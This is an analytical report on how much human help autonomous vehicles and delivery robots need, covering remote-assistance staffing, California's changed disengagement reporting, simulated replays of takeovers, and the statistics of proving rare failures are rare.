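Waymo has disclosed more about its remote staff than about their workload. About half of the roughly 70 agents on duty are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Staff only advise, with one exception. An event response team in the United States handles crashes and safety incidents, and its members can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The count of 70 includes this team.

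These figures give a rough upper limit on how much attention each ride receives. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride takes at most 106 seconds of an agent's time, or about 10 seconds per mile.

That limit is much less reassuring than the ratio of one agent to 43 cars. If a session takes 30 seconds, agents who were never idle could answer one about every three miles, roughly as often as Cruise's cars started sessions. If they were busy for 10% of their shifts, the rate would be one every 28 miles, and at 1% it would be one every 280 miles. Waymo's staffing is compatible with all of these rates, so knowing the number of agents isn't enough to work out the missing number of requests.

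The location of the agents affects the delay. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those abroad, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for advice. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is stopped while an agent confirms whether a road is closed, but it matters more if the scene changes before the agent finishes answering.

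### Tesla's small fleet

Tesla had 59 robotaxis in June 2026, all in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted at least 500 in the Austin area alone by the end of 2025. Tesla had not disclosed the size of the fleet before new regulations made it public.

Tesla has so few cars that it could assign a remote worker to each one and still have fewer people on duty than Waymo. A small fleet can therefore run without safety drivers while depending heavily on remote staff, and passengers would not notice. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars at low speed. The company has not published how often they drive or give advice, and outsiders cannot tell how many people a larger fleet would need.

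### Remote driving at Vay

At Vay, a remote driver brings an empty rental car to the customer, who then drives it. Counting how often this car needs a human would be meaningless, since a human always drives it. The Las Vegas rate measures how often safety drivers corrected learners, and is one intervention every 78 km (49 miles).

The remote drivers at Vay were trainees, and their supervisors were teaching them as well as preventing accidents, so comparing that figure with Waymo's 19,234 miles per disengagement doesn't show that Waymo's software drives hundreds of times better than a remote human. A more basic difference for staffing is that remote driving requires one person for every moving car, however few mistakes that person makes. A remote-driving company can save labour only while its cars are parked or customers are driving them.

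### Delivery robots in Seoul

Delivery robots travel slowly on pavements, so an operator can often let them stop and wait. In Seoul, the robots Woowa Brothers runs for its Baemin delivery service covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention after two years of commercial operation, according to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), which cites The Korea Times. The figure is the company's own count, and there seems to be no published study that defines intervention or gives the total distance.

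The share of distance a robot drives by itself does not show how often people intervene. The remaining 0.8% is eight metres in every kilometre. If a person steers the robot for 10 metres each time, interventions happen every 1.25 km on average, and if each one lasts for 100 metres, they happen every 12.5 km. Distance can also understate how long the robot needs help, because a person may spend five minutes working out how to free a jammed wheel while the robot hardly moves.

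The staffing figures are more informative. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original number, while the number of robots per operator rose roughly seven to ten times, from two or three to more than 20. This is about what one would expect if the operators' workload came mainly from interventions. Although all the figures come from the company, this is the clearest published example of a falling intervention rate leading to fewer people per machine.

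Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in the United States, reported in December 2026 that a new navigation model had cut interventions by a third. If the remaining interventions take as long as before, each person could supervise 50% more robots. But without the original rate, it is unclear whether interventions fell from 30 a day to 20 or from three to two.

### What companies do not disclose

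Seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff help: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies" and offered a briefing that would protect the company's proprietary information. May Mobility said that its rate was constantly changing and that, without a standard definition, such numbers were not comparable and could mislead.

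Five of the seven companies disclosed their average communication delay, in some cases separately for each direction. Companies that measure delays to the millisecond can presumably also count sessions. Aurora told Markey that it records every session from the moment a specialist opens the software.

Several other figures are missing for most fleets:

- how many requests a person answers, as opposed to the software resolving them first;
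- how long a session lasts, and how many requests arrive in the busiest hour;
- how often remote staff give wrong advice;
- how many needs for help were missed.

The companies could publish the first two from their existing logs, but they would need to review a sample of sessions for the third. The last is hard to measure even inside a company.

### Why California dropped disengagements

California ended disengagement reporting when its new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department agreed with companies that people often switch off autonomous mode for routine or discretionary reasons, especially when a safety driver is present, and that such events do not necessarily indicate a failure.

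A cautious company that tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than a reckless one, though the cautious company's tests may be safer. Ranking companies by their disengagement counts also gave them a reason to discourage takeovers, so low counts can mislead.

However, the department's explanation oddly describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, when the rule's text covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. If companies were reporting routine events as well, the DMV could have enforced the definition or made it clearer. Instead, it chose to abandon the measure, after the industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports.

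Four new kinds of data replace the old count:

- **System failures.** A company reports a takeover if the person was responding to a malfunction that stopped the automated system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilised vehicles.** These reports cover driverless vehicles that become stuck, with the time, the place and the speed limit of the road.
- **Hard braking.** An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
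- **Miles travelled.** This provides the exposure for calculating rates.

Collision reports continue alongside them, and since July 2026 police have also been able to issue notices when a self-driving car breaks traffic law. The duties depend on the permit, as the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

| Data | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
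|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilised vehicles | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Remote-assistance sessions | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The biggest improvement is that commercial services must now report stuck vehicles and mileage. The state's data will include the kind of stop that San Francisco officials recorded in 2023, along with a mileage total to compare it with.

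The braking measure is also more objective than a disengagement, since a computer can apply the threshold regardless of why anyone acted. But it excludes streets with limits of 25 or 30 mph, where robotaxis encounter many pedestrians. The DMV excluded them because it wanted to avoid counting harmless or even praiseworthy braking, and judged that sudden braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads.

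Companies must still judge what counts as a system failure. In the 2023 reports, Ward attributes 1,926 disengagements, or 29% of the total, to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. If the software expects a cyclist to stop and the cyclist keeps going, one company may call this a malfunction, while another may say that the system worked normally but made a poor prediction. Takeovers classified the second way could be missing from the new data, even though the driver had to act.

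### The case for a public count

The old reports were flawed, but Claims Journal (2020) called their mileage and disengagement figures the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Outsiders could see from them that Waymo's rate had worsened with a new vehicle, or that Nuro's was worse than in its own earlier results. Even the old data are becoming harder to find, because the DMV archives reports after two years and supplies them by email on request (Tan, 2022). Tan's *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports* collects copies for other researchers.

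The California Legislature had considered the opposite approach in a 2024 bill, *AB3061*, which would have extended disengagement reporting to commercial services. The bill noted that the DMV had mainly expected people to own self-driving cars when it wrote its rules, and that the industry had since turned to ride-hailing. Extending the old definition would still have left out remote advice, which never counted as a disengagement.

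The new data can show where a vehicle failed, but not how much human work keeps a fleet moving. Two fleets could each drive a million miles with ten immobilisations and file identical reports to the state, even if one contacted a person every five miles and the other every 500. People would handle up to 200,000 requests for the first fleet and 2,000 for the second, so the first would be far more exposed to a power cut, a failed phone network or an understaffed night shift.

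The DMV also dropped a proposed requirement for companies to state how many people retrieve stranded vehicles, where those people are and how fast they respond. It accepted the argument that these details change with operations. The DMV can still ask for them after an incident, but it would then learn too late that a fleet had outgrown its staff.

May Mobility objects that the numbers are not comparable, which is a reason to define them properly. A regulator could ask for the number of requests, human answers, and answers that changed the vehicle's plan, each per thousand miles. This would show how many requests the cars resolved without human help. If the regulator also asked for the number of requests in the busiest hour and the average session length, outsiders could work out $\lambda$ and $\mu$ in the staffing formula and check whether enough people were on duty.

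If companies publish how often their cars request help, they might make the cars request it less often, even when they should. That risk is a good reason not to set targets for the number of requests or rank companies by it. It is a weaker reason to keep the number secret, because fewer requests save a company money whether or not the number is published.

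## Does a low intervention rate show that little help was needed?

A fleet's intervention count can fall because the software has improved. It can also fall because people overlook more of the moments when the software is in trouble, and a log of interventions looks the same in both cases. Let $N$ be the number of times a system needs help per million miles, $s$ the share of those needs that people meet, and $U$ the number of interventions that nobody needed. The number of interventions $I$ and the number of missed needs $M$ are then

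$$I=sN+U,\qquad M=(1-s)N.$$

The log contains $I$, but safety depends on $M$. Even splitting $I$ into its two parts is hard, because we can't observe what would have happened without the takeover. If a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, we don't learn whether the software would have braked too.

Suppose that, per million miles, system A asks for help 100 times and misses one need, while system B asks 10 times and misses five. B's intervention rate is a tenth of A's, but if every missed need is equally dangerous, B is five times as dangerous. B may still be the more capable system. If all the requests were necessary and people answered them correctly, A needed help 101 times and got it in 99% of cases, while B needed help 15 times and got it in 67%.

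B would probably look better than A in a short trial. In 100,000 miles, A makes about ten requests and B makes one. If missed needs follow a Poisson process, B has a 61% chance of having none over that distance.

### What lowers the count

| Why the count falls | What happens to missed needs |
|---|---|
| The software improves | They fall, if people stay as attentive |
| Safety drivers make fewer needless takeovers | No change |
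| Safety drivers pay less attention | They rise |
| The cars move to easier roads | They fall, but only on those roads |
| The software waits longer before requesting help | They may rise |
| The company leaves some takeovers out of its reports | No change |

Companies typically tell safety drivers to take over if they have any doubts, and what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and companies, according to the blog post *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*. This caution raises $U$. Uber's entire explanation in one Californian report from 2018 was "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion".

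In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) analysed 14,282 disengagements from 2014 to 2020. Test drivers started more than 80% of them, and more than 75% resulted from errors in the car's perception, mapping, planning or control. So at least 55% were both started by a driver and due to a system error, and it would be wrong to dismiss driver-started takeovers as nervousness. An error might still have done no harm if the driver had waited.

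Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing about safety arguments for autonomous systems, list several other influences on the count. Drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. Engineers may change the threshold at which the software disengages by itself. The mix of roads also affects the count. If a car needs help 100 times per million miles in the city and 10 times on motorways, raising the motorway share of its miles from 50% to 90% cuts the average from 55 to 19 without any change in the software.

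A company judged by how many takeovers it reports also has a reason to discourage them. Bloomfield and colleagues found that some manufacturers did not report manual disengagements they considered unnecessary. This is evidence that manufacturers used discretion in reporting, but it does not show that anyone told drivers to hold back. Even without an instruction, a driver who knows that each takeover counts against the team may wait another second to see whether the car reacts. At 25 mph, the car travels 11 metres in that second.

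### Attention when little goes wrong

Waymo reported one disengagement per 29,945 miles in California in 2020. At that rate, a safety driver averaging 20 mph for 30 hours a week would go about 50 working weeks between reportable events, and staying alert for that long is a different task from driving.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews studies of California's early reports, in which drivers' reaction times averaged 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, compared with 1.13 seconds for braking in an ordinary car. However, these times were measured from when the car alerted the driver to a failure. A driver gets no alert when the software has failed to see a cyclist, and these cases are the most likely to become missed needs.

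Some of the same studies predicted that reactions would slow as drivers gained trust. Ward describes a related finding from the first year of reports, that drivers who trusted the car less took over sooner. Simulator experiments reviewed by Zhang and colleagues also found that people took over less well when they were mentally busy, short of time or in heavy traffic. Tasks that occupied their eyes and hands impaired takeovers more than listening and speaking did. But people perceive less risk in a simulator than on a road, and none of these results directly measures how many dangers a safety driver overlooks as takeovers become rare.

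Even a modest loss of attention by safety drivers could outweigh a large improvement in software. Suppose a car needs help 100 times per million miles and its safety drivers catch 99% of those cases. They intervene 99 times and miss one. A new version needs help only 50 times, but the drivers have relaxed and catch 90%, so they intervene 45 times and miss five. The intervention rate has more than halved, but the number of missed cases has increased fivefold.

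A company could estimate $s$ by staging faults. Song and colleagues mention that some disengagements in the Californian data were planned as part of tests that deliberately introduced faults. If drivers on a closed track caught 45 of 50 staged faults, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% range of 78% to 97%. Drivers who expect a test are probably more alert than usual, so even a large number of trials could overestimate $s$ unless the faults surprise them.

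### Replaying takeovers in simulation

The main remedy for hidden outcomes is to replay each takeover in a simulator, this time without the human. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. The method has four steps:

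1. The simulator runs the car's software from the moment of the takeover, using the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration. It calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
2. It compares this path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlap, the replay counts as having no contact.
3. If they do overlap, a model of human reactions replaces the other person's recorded movements.
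4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity from the speeds and the angle of impact.

The third step matters because other people responded to what the safety driver did. Suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The car behind has no reason to brake. If the replay kept that car's recorded speed, the car would hit the slowing Waymo, although a real driver would probably have braked.

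Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover, so safety drivers prevented 27 contacts altogether. They could do little about being hit from behind, but they avoided almost every crossing or turning collision. These are more dangerous, accounting for 24% of fatal crashes on comparable American roads, against 5% for rear-end collisions. The actual contacts were mostly minor bumps from behind, so anyone who judged the software by them would have missed the type of crash that removing the safety driver would have made more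 common.

Nearly all 47 contacts involved a mistake by another road user, and none would be expected to cause severe injuries. But Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to learn much about how often severe crashes happen.

The replays also show that few takeovers prevent a collision, since more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If that share applies to these miles, the 29 simulated contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements, or one every 210 miles. That is over 140 times the rate Waymo reported in California for 2020. The two rates cover different cities and years, and they also define disengagements differently, since Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated mode, including routine ones.

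A takeover can be necessary even if no contact would have followed. A replay that checked only for contact would not flag a car driving past a school bus while children were boarding, as the Waymo car did in Austin. A few seconds of simulation also would not show that a car would have stayed stuck for an hour. The method also misses cases where the safety driver should have taken over but did not, unless a collision followed. It helps separate $sN$ from $U$ but leaves most of $M$ uncounted.

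Waymo still uses replays, alongside other evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company considers before releasing new software. One of them, predicted collision risk, combines actual and simulated collisions and near collisions, and compares the resulting rate per million miles with an adjusted rate for human drivers. Separate criteria cover traffic rules and cars that stop improperly or get stranded, so they address some of the problems that looking only for contact would miss. However, Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the criteria are.

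Waymo's newer simulator generates camera and lidar data for places the car never reached, so a replay can follow a completely different route from the original drive. Waymo (2026) uses it to test, for example, whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going. The images can look realistic even if the simulated people behave wrongly, so better graphics do not show that the simulated outcome is right.

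Replays can also help engineers decide what to fix. Retraining the software after every casual takeover might make it too cautious. *DRARL* (2025) tests a method that checks whether a fault in the driving policy led to each takeover and skips the retraining if it finds none.

### Can simulated road users be trusted?

A small difference in a simulated driver's reaction time can decide whether a crash happens. Suppose a Waymo car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared, and a car 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, brakes just as hard once its driver reacts. If that driver reacts in one second, the cars stop 5 metres apart. If the driver takes longer than 1.33 seconds, the cars collide, and at two seconds the impact is at about 25 mph.

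Schwall and colleagues' models produce a single reaction for each situation. If that reaction took one second, 1,000 replays of this event would produce no collisions. But if one in 20 real drivers took longer than 1.33 seconds to react, we would expect about 50 collisions. A simulator that sampled from the range of human reactions would assign each takeover a probability of collision $p_i$, and the expected number of collisions would be the sum of these probabilities. Schwall and colleagues suggest this as a possible improvement.

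Their method is also biased towards finding no contact. The reaction model runs only when the paths already overlap, so it can remove a collision from the count but never add one. A real driver watching the Waymo might have swerved into its path, or a distracted one might have failed to brake. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that errors are possible in both directions.

Bärgman, Boda and Dozza also found in 2017 that the choice of driver model had a large effect on the estimated benefit of driver-assistance systems, according to *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019). In a pilot for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a widely used car-following model produced no contacts on its default settings because the simulated driver always kept a large gap. The researchers had to vary the drivers from timid to aggressive to get a realistic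 range. The problem is common because standard models of following and changing lanes describe driving without crashes, as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out.

Errors can also make simulated drivers too reckless. Real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, but simulated drivers in two earlier crash simulators mostly accelerated. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a simulator that reproduces the braking. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) reports that checks this detailed are infrequent, and that crashes simulated from normal driving data differed substantially from those in detailed crash databases.

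Models that learn from recorded traffic are trained only on how other people reacted to what the car actually did. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that a model can match such recordings closely and still predict the wrong reactions once the car does something else. A replayed takeover depends on those reactions. Several recent driving benchmarks avoid this problem by using simulated road users that follow fixed rules or repeat their recorded movements, according to *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), but these road users cannot respond realistically either.

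Waymo's 2020 replays are less prone to these problems than a simulation of a whole journey, because each replay starts from a real situation and lasts only seconds, and because Waymo calibrated its reaction models on real collisions and near collisions. However, the models are proprietary, and Schwall and colleagues do not report how often the models correctly predict a real person's reaction.

Driverless operation is a direct test because nobody is there to take over. The Phoenix miles with safety drivers had about 7.5 contacts per million miles, counting both actual and simulated ones. At that rate, 65,000 driverless miles would produce 0.5 contacts on average. There was one, which is consistent with that rate but also with a much higher or lower one.

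Replays do improve the incentives. Needless takeovers don't increase the number of simulated contacts, so a company judged by that number has no reason to discourage caution. But the company could lower the number by choosing simulated drivers with quick reactions. An outside examiner could check for this by replaying the same takeovers with several driver models.

Researchers face the same problem with AI software agents when they use a language model to play the human user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. A company that tested an agent only with simulated users would probably underestimate how often the agent needs help.

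### Do disengagements predict crashes?

Studies of disengagements and crashes give shares ranging from under 0.1% to 68%, largely because they measure different things:

| What was measured | Share |
|---|---:|
| Disengagements in California's reports that a crash followed, 2014–2017 | 0.6% |
| Reported manual disengagements by Google/Waymo that would have ended in a collision without the driver | about 20% |
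| All Waymo disengagements in Phoenix that would have led to contact without the driver | under 0.1% |
| Disengagements within crash reports that an immediate collision followed, 2015–2019 | 68% |

The 0.6% is one crash per 178 disengagements, a result Song and colleagues cite from an earlier study. It measures what happened after a human took over, so it would be zero if safety drivers prevented every crash, however dangerous the software was.

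The 20% figure that Bloomfield and colleagues give comes from simulations by Google and Waymo that remove the human's contribution. It is far above the Phoenix share because it covers only manual takeovers that the company had reported to the state, while the Phoenix share also includes routine ones. Adding thousands of harmless takeovers to a dataset lowers the share that prevented a crash without changing the number of crashes that drivers prevented.

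Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes, of which 24%, or about 40, involved a disengagement. In 68% of those, or roughly 27, the collision came immediately after the disengagement. In some, the driver may have taken over because a crash was already unavoidable. The sample excludes the thousands of disengagements that ended safely, so the 68% cannot be used to predict what follows a typical takeover.

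Comparing companies shows no simple relationship between disengagement rates and crash rates either. Waymo and Cruise reported almost the same disengagement rate in California for 2020, but Song and colleagues give crash rates of 15 per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise over 2015 to 2019. The disengagement and crash figures cover different periods, and Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco while Waymo tested in Santa Clara County. Both crash rates also reflect the work of safety drivers, as Song and colleagues caution, so neither measures the quality of the software alone.

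### What an intervention rate measures well

An intervention rate is a good measure of workload. If each request takes two minutes, system A needs 200 minutes of human time per million miles and system B needs 20, whether or not the requests were necessary. Hickert and colleagues' staffing formula likewise does not distinguish needless calls from necessary ones. The total used for staffing should therefore include $U$. Missed needs add no work until someone has to deal with the consequences.

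The rate can also track change within one system if the roads, the instructions to staff and the definition of an intervention stay the same. Vay's training programme nearly met these requirements, because the approved conditions stayed the same and Hans and Adamy used video to classify each intervention afterwards. The learners' average speed rose from 11.2 to 14.4 mph as interventions became rarer, so slower driving does not explain the improvement.

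Even here, the group changed, since all 25 learners contributed to the first 200 km of experience but only 16 contributed beyond 500 km. If the weaker learners left, the average intervention rate would have fallen without anyone improving. The safety drivers may also have come to trust the learners and waited longer before stepping in. Comparing each learner's rate with their own earlier rate would deal with the first problem. Having reviewers check a random sample of the videos for moments when a learner needed help but didn't get it would help with the second.

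## How much trouble-free operation shows that a serious failure is rare?

Deaths and serious injuries are harder to overlook than a moment when a car needed help and didn't get it, so counting them avoids much of the trouble with intervention counts. But they are so rare that a fleet more dangerous than human drivers can still cover millions of miles without killing anyone. A record without deaths has to be very long before it shows that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers.

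### The rule of three

If serious failures follow a Poisson process with a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence bound on its hourly failure rate, because a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring at any higher rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If ten delivery robots work a total of 1,000 hours without injuring anyone, we can be 95% confident that they cause fewer than three injuries per 1,000 hours. They might never injure anyone, or they might injure someone every 400 hours on average.

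The 3 increases if failures occur. It becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

### The distance needed to match human drivers

In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to 435 million miles.

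Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. Their formulas give these distances, in millions of miles:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No events, so the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8,800 | 125 | 51 |
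| A rate 20% lower, with a 50% chance of success | 5,000 | 70 | 28 |
| A rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11,000 | 161 | 65 |

The last two rows account for the possibility that a fleet really is 20% safer but has an unlucky run and fails to show it. At 5 billion miles, such a fleet has only an even chance of showing that it is safer, so 11 billion is the better figure for planning.

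It takes far more driving to show a modest improvement over human drivers than to establish a clean record, because the fleet's death rate is so close to theirs. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average and the safer fleet 2.4, a difference too small to detect by counting deaths. If the fleet were ten times as safe as human drivers, it would probably have no deaths over that distance, and the difference would soon be obvious.

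Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test driving alone before releasing them. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive over four million miles a week. At that rate they would reach 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take about 55 years. Most of these miles come from a public service, so passengers and pedestrians take the risk before the evidence about deaths is available.

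### Why a clean past supports only a short forecast

Engineers of aircraft software ran into this problem decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this software sometimes had to have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand computers running in parallel about 340 years.

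Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none that worked. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they still need too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side would help if they failed independently, but testing for independence at such low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system. Mobileye's plan for three separate perception subsystems depends on the same assumption of independence.

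Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $s$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda=\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

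If $s$ equals $t$, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through another. An assessor who wants to be 95% sure of another year without failure needs to have seen 19 such years already. A fleet that drove 208 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace, would need to drive almost four billion miles without a death before anyone could be 95% sure that there would be none in the next year.

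A year without a serious failure is still good evidence about the following week, and for many systems that is enough. A farm vehicle on private land might only need to fail less than once in 1,000 miles, and about 3,000 miles without a failure would show this. But a short trial is weak evidence about how a large fleet will perform over many years.

### Giving credit for what engineers already know

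The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In December 2025, a researcher who helped develop an alternative objected to this in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand.

Bayesian statistics can include that confidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor to state only a few beliefs. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then considers all the priors that fit those beliefs and uses the one that gives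 the least favourable answer.

Suppose the developers aim for a death rate of $\varepsilon$, a hundredth of the human rate $p$, and the assessor is 90% confident that they have achieved it. With a clean record, the least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 10% just above $p$, because a rate that only just fails the requirement takes the most trouble-free driving to rule out.

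If the assessor's initial confidence is $\theta$, the probability that the car meets the requirement after $n$ clean miles is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln\!\left(19\,\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

| Confidence before driving that the goal has been met | Clean miles needed |
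|---:|---:|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives the goal even odds needs almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock, while a sceptic needs much more.

A proof can reduce the driving needed by raising $\theta$. Suppose reviews and simulations justify 50% confidence that a new car meets the goal. Its engineers then prove that a simple backup braking system, separate from the machine-learning software, meets the goal if certain assumptions about sensors, brakes and other drivers hold. The assessor's confidence rises to 80%, with the remaining doubt mainly about those assumptions. This reduces the driving needed by 129 million miles, or about 32 weeks at Waymo's pace. If measurements of brakes and sensors then raise the confidence to 90%, the driving needed falls by another 75 million miles.

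The saving is justified only if the 80% is. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on history, as the share of similar systems with similar evidence that later proved free of safety faults. Self-driving cars have little history of that kind. If $\theta$ is 95%, the method requires no driving, so a company that could choose its own $\theta$ could set it high enough to avoid testing.

An assessor who has expressed confidence only that the car's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ can never use this method to conclude that the rate is lower than $\varepsilon$, however many miles the car drives without a failure.

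With 90% initial confidence, a single death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car belongs to the bad 10%. If the lowest possible rate were one in $10^{12}$ miles instead, 920 million miles would be enough. This is a weakness of the method, because after a death the result depends heavily on a lower limit that nobody can check.

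Zhao and colleagues show that the most conservative prior for estimating the probability of meeting a target differs from the most conservative prior for estimating the average failure rate, and that using either in place of the other makes the answer too optimistic.

### When old miles stop counting

Every calculation above assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's published crash record combines every software version it has run without a human driver. Suppose a company replaced its software every eight weeks while driving four million miles a week. Each version would cover 32 million miles, and driving that far without a death would show only that the death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, which is almost nine times the human rate.

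Restarting the count of trouble-free miles after every update would be too strict if most updates change little. A simple backup system that updates don't change may determine the rate of serious failures, which is an argument for pooling miles across versions. Serious-injury crashes are also common enough to check each version separately. Human drivers would be involved in about seven over 32 million miles on the streets Waymo uses, so a version with none over that distance would already differ noticeably from human drivers.

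Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old record should count after a new version or a move to a new city. They start with the car that has driven 69 million clean miles in city A and has just met the 95% standard there:

| Confidence that city B is no more dangerous for the car | Further clean miles needed in B |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

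A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With 80% confidence, the car needs more driving in B than it needed in A. This looks absurd, but it happens because the assessor's 90% confidence in the design applies only to how it performs in A. In the least favourable case, the car is almost perfect in A and just misses the requirement in B, so no amount of driving in A can expose the problem. An assessor who has direct reasons to trust the design in B should state that trust as a separate belief.

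Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon begin driving without anyone behind the wheel in Denver, where it often snows. Waymo says its current cities get little or no snow, so neither its crash record nor the human benchmark provides much evidence about driving in snow.

Failures can also come in clusters. If one flaw causes an average of five deaths at a time, $n$ miles without a death limit the rate of clusters to $3/n$ per mile, but the rate of deaths only to $15/n$. Showing that a system matches the human death rate then takes almost 1.4 billion miles without a death instead of 275 million.

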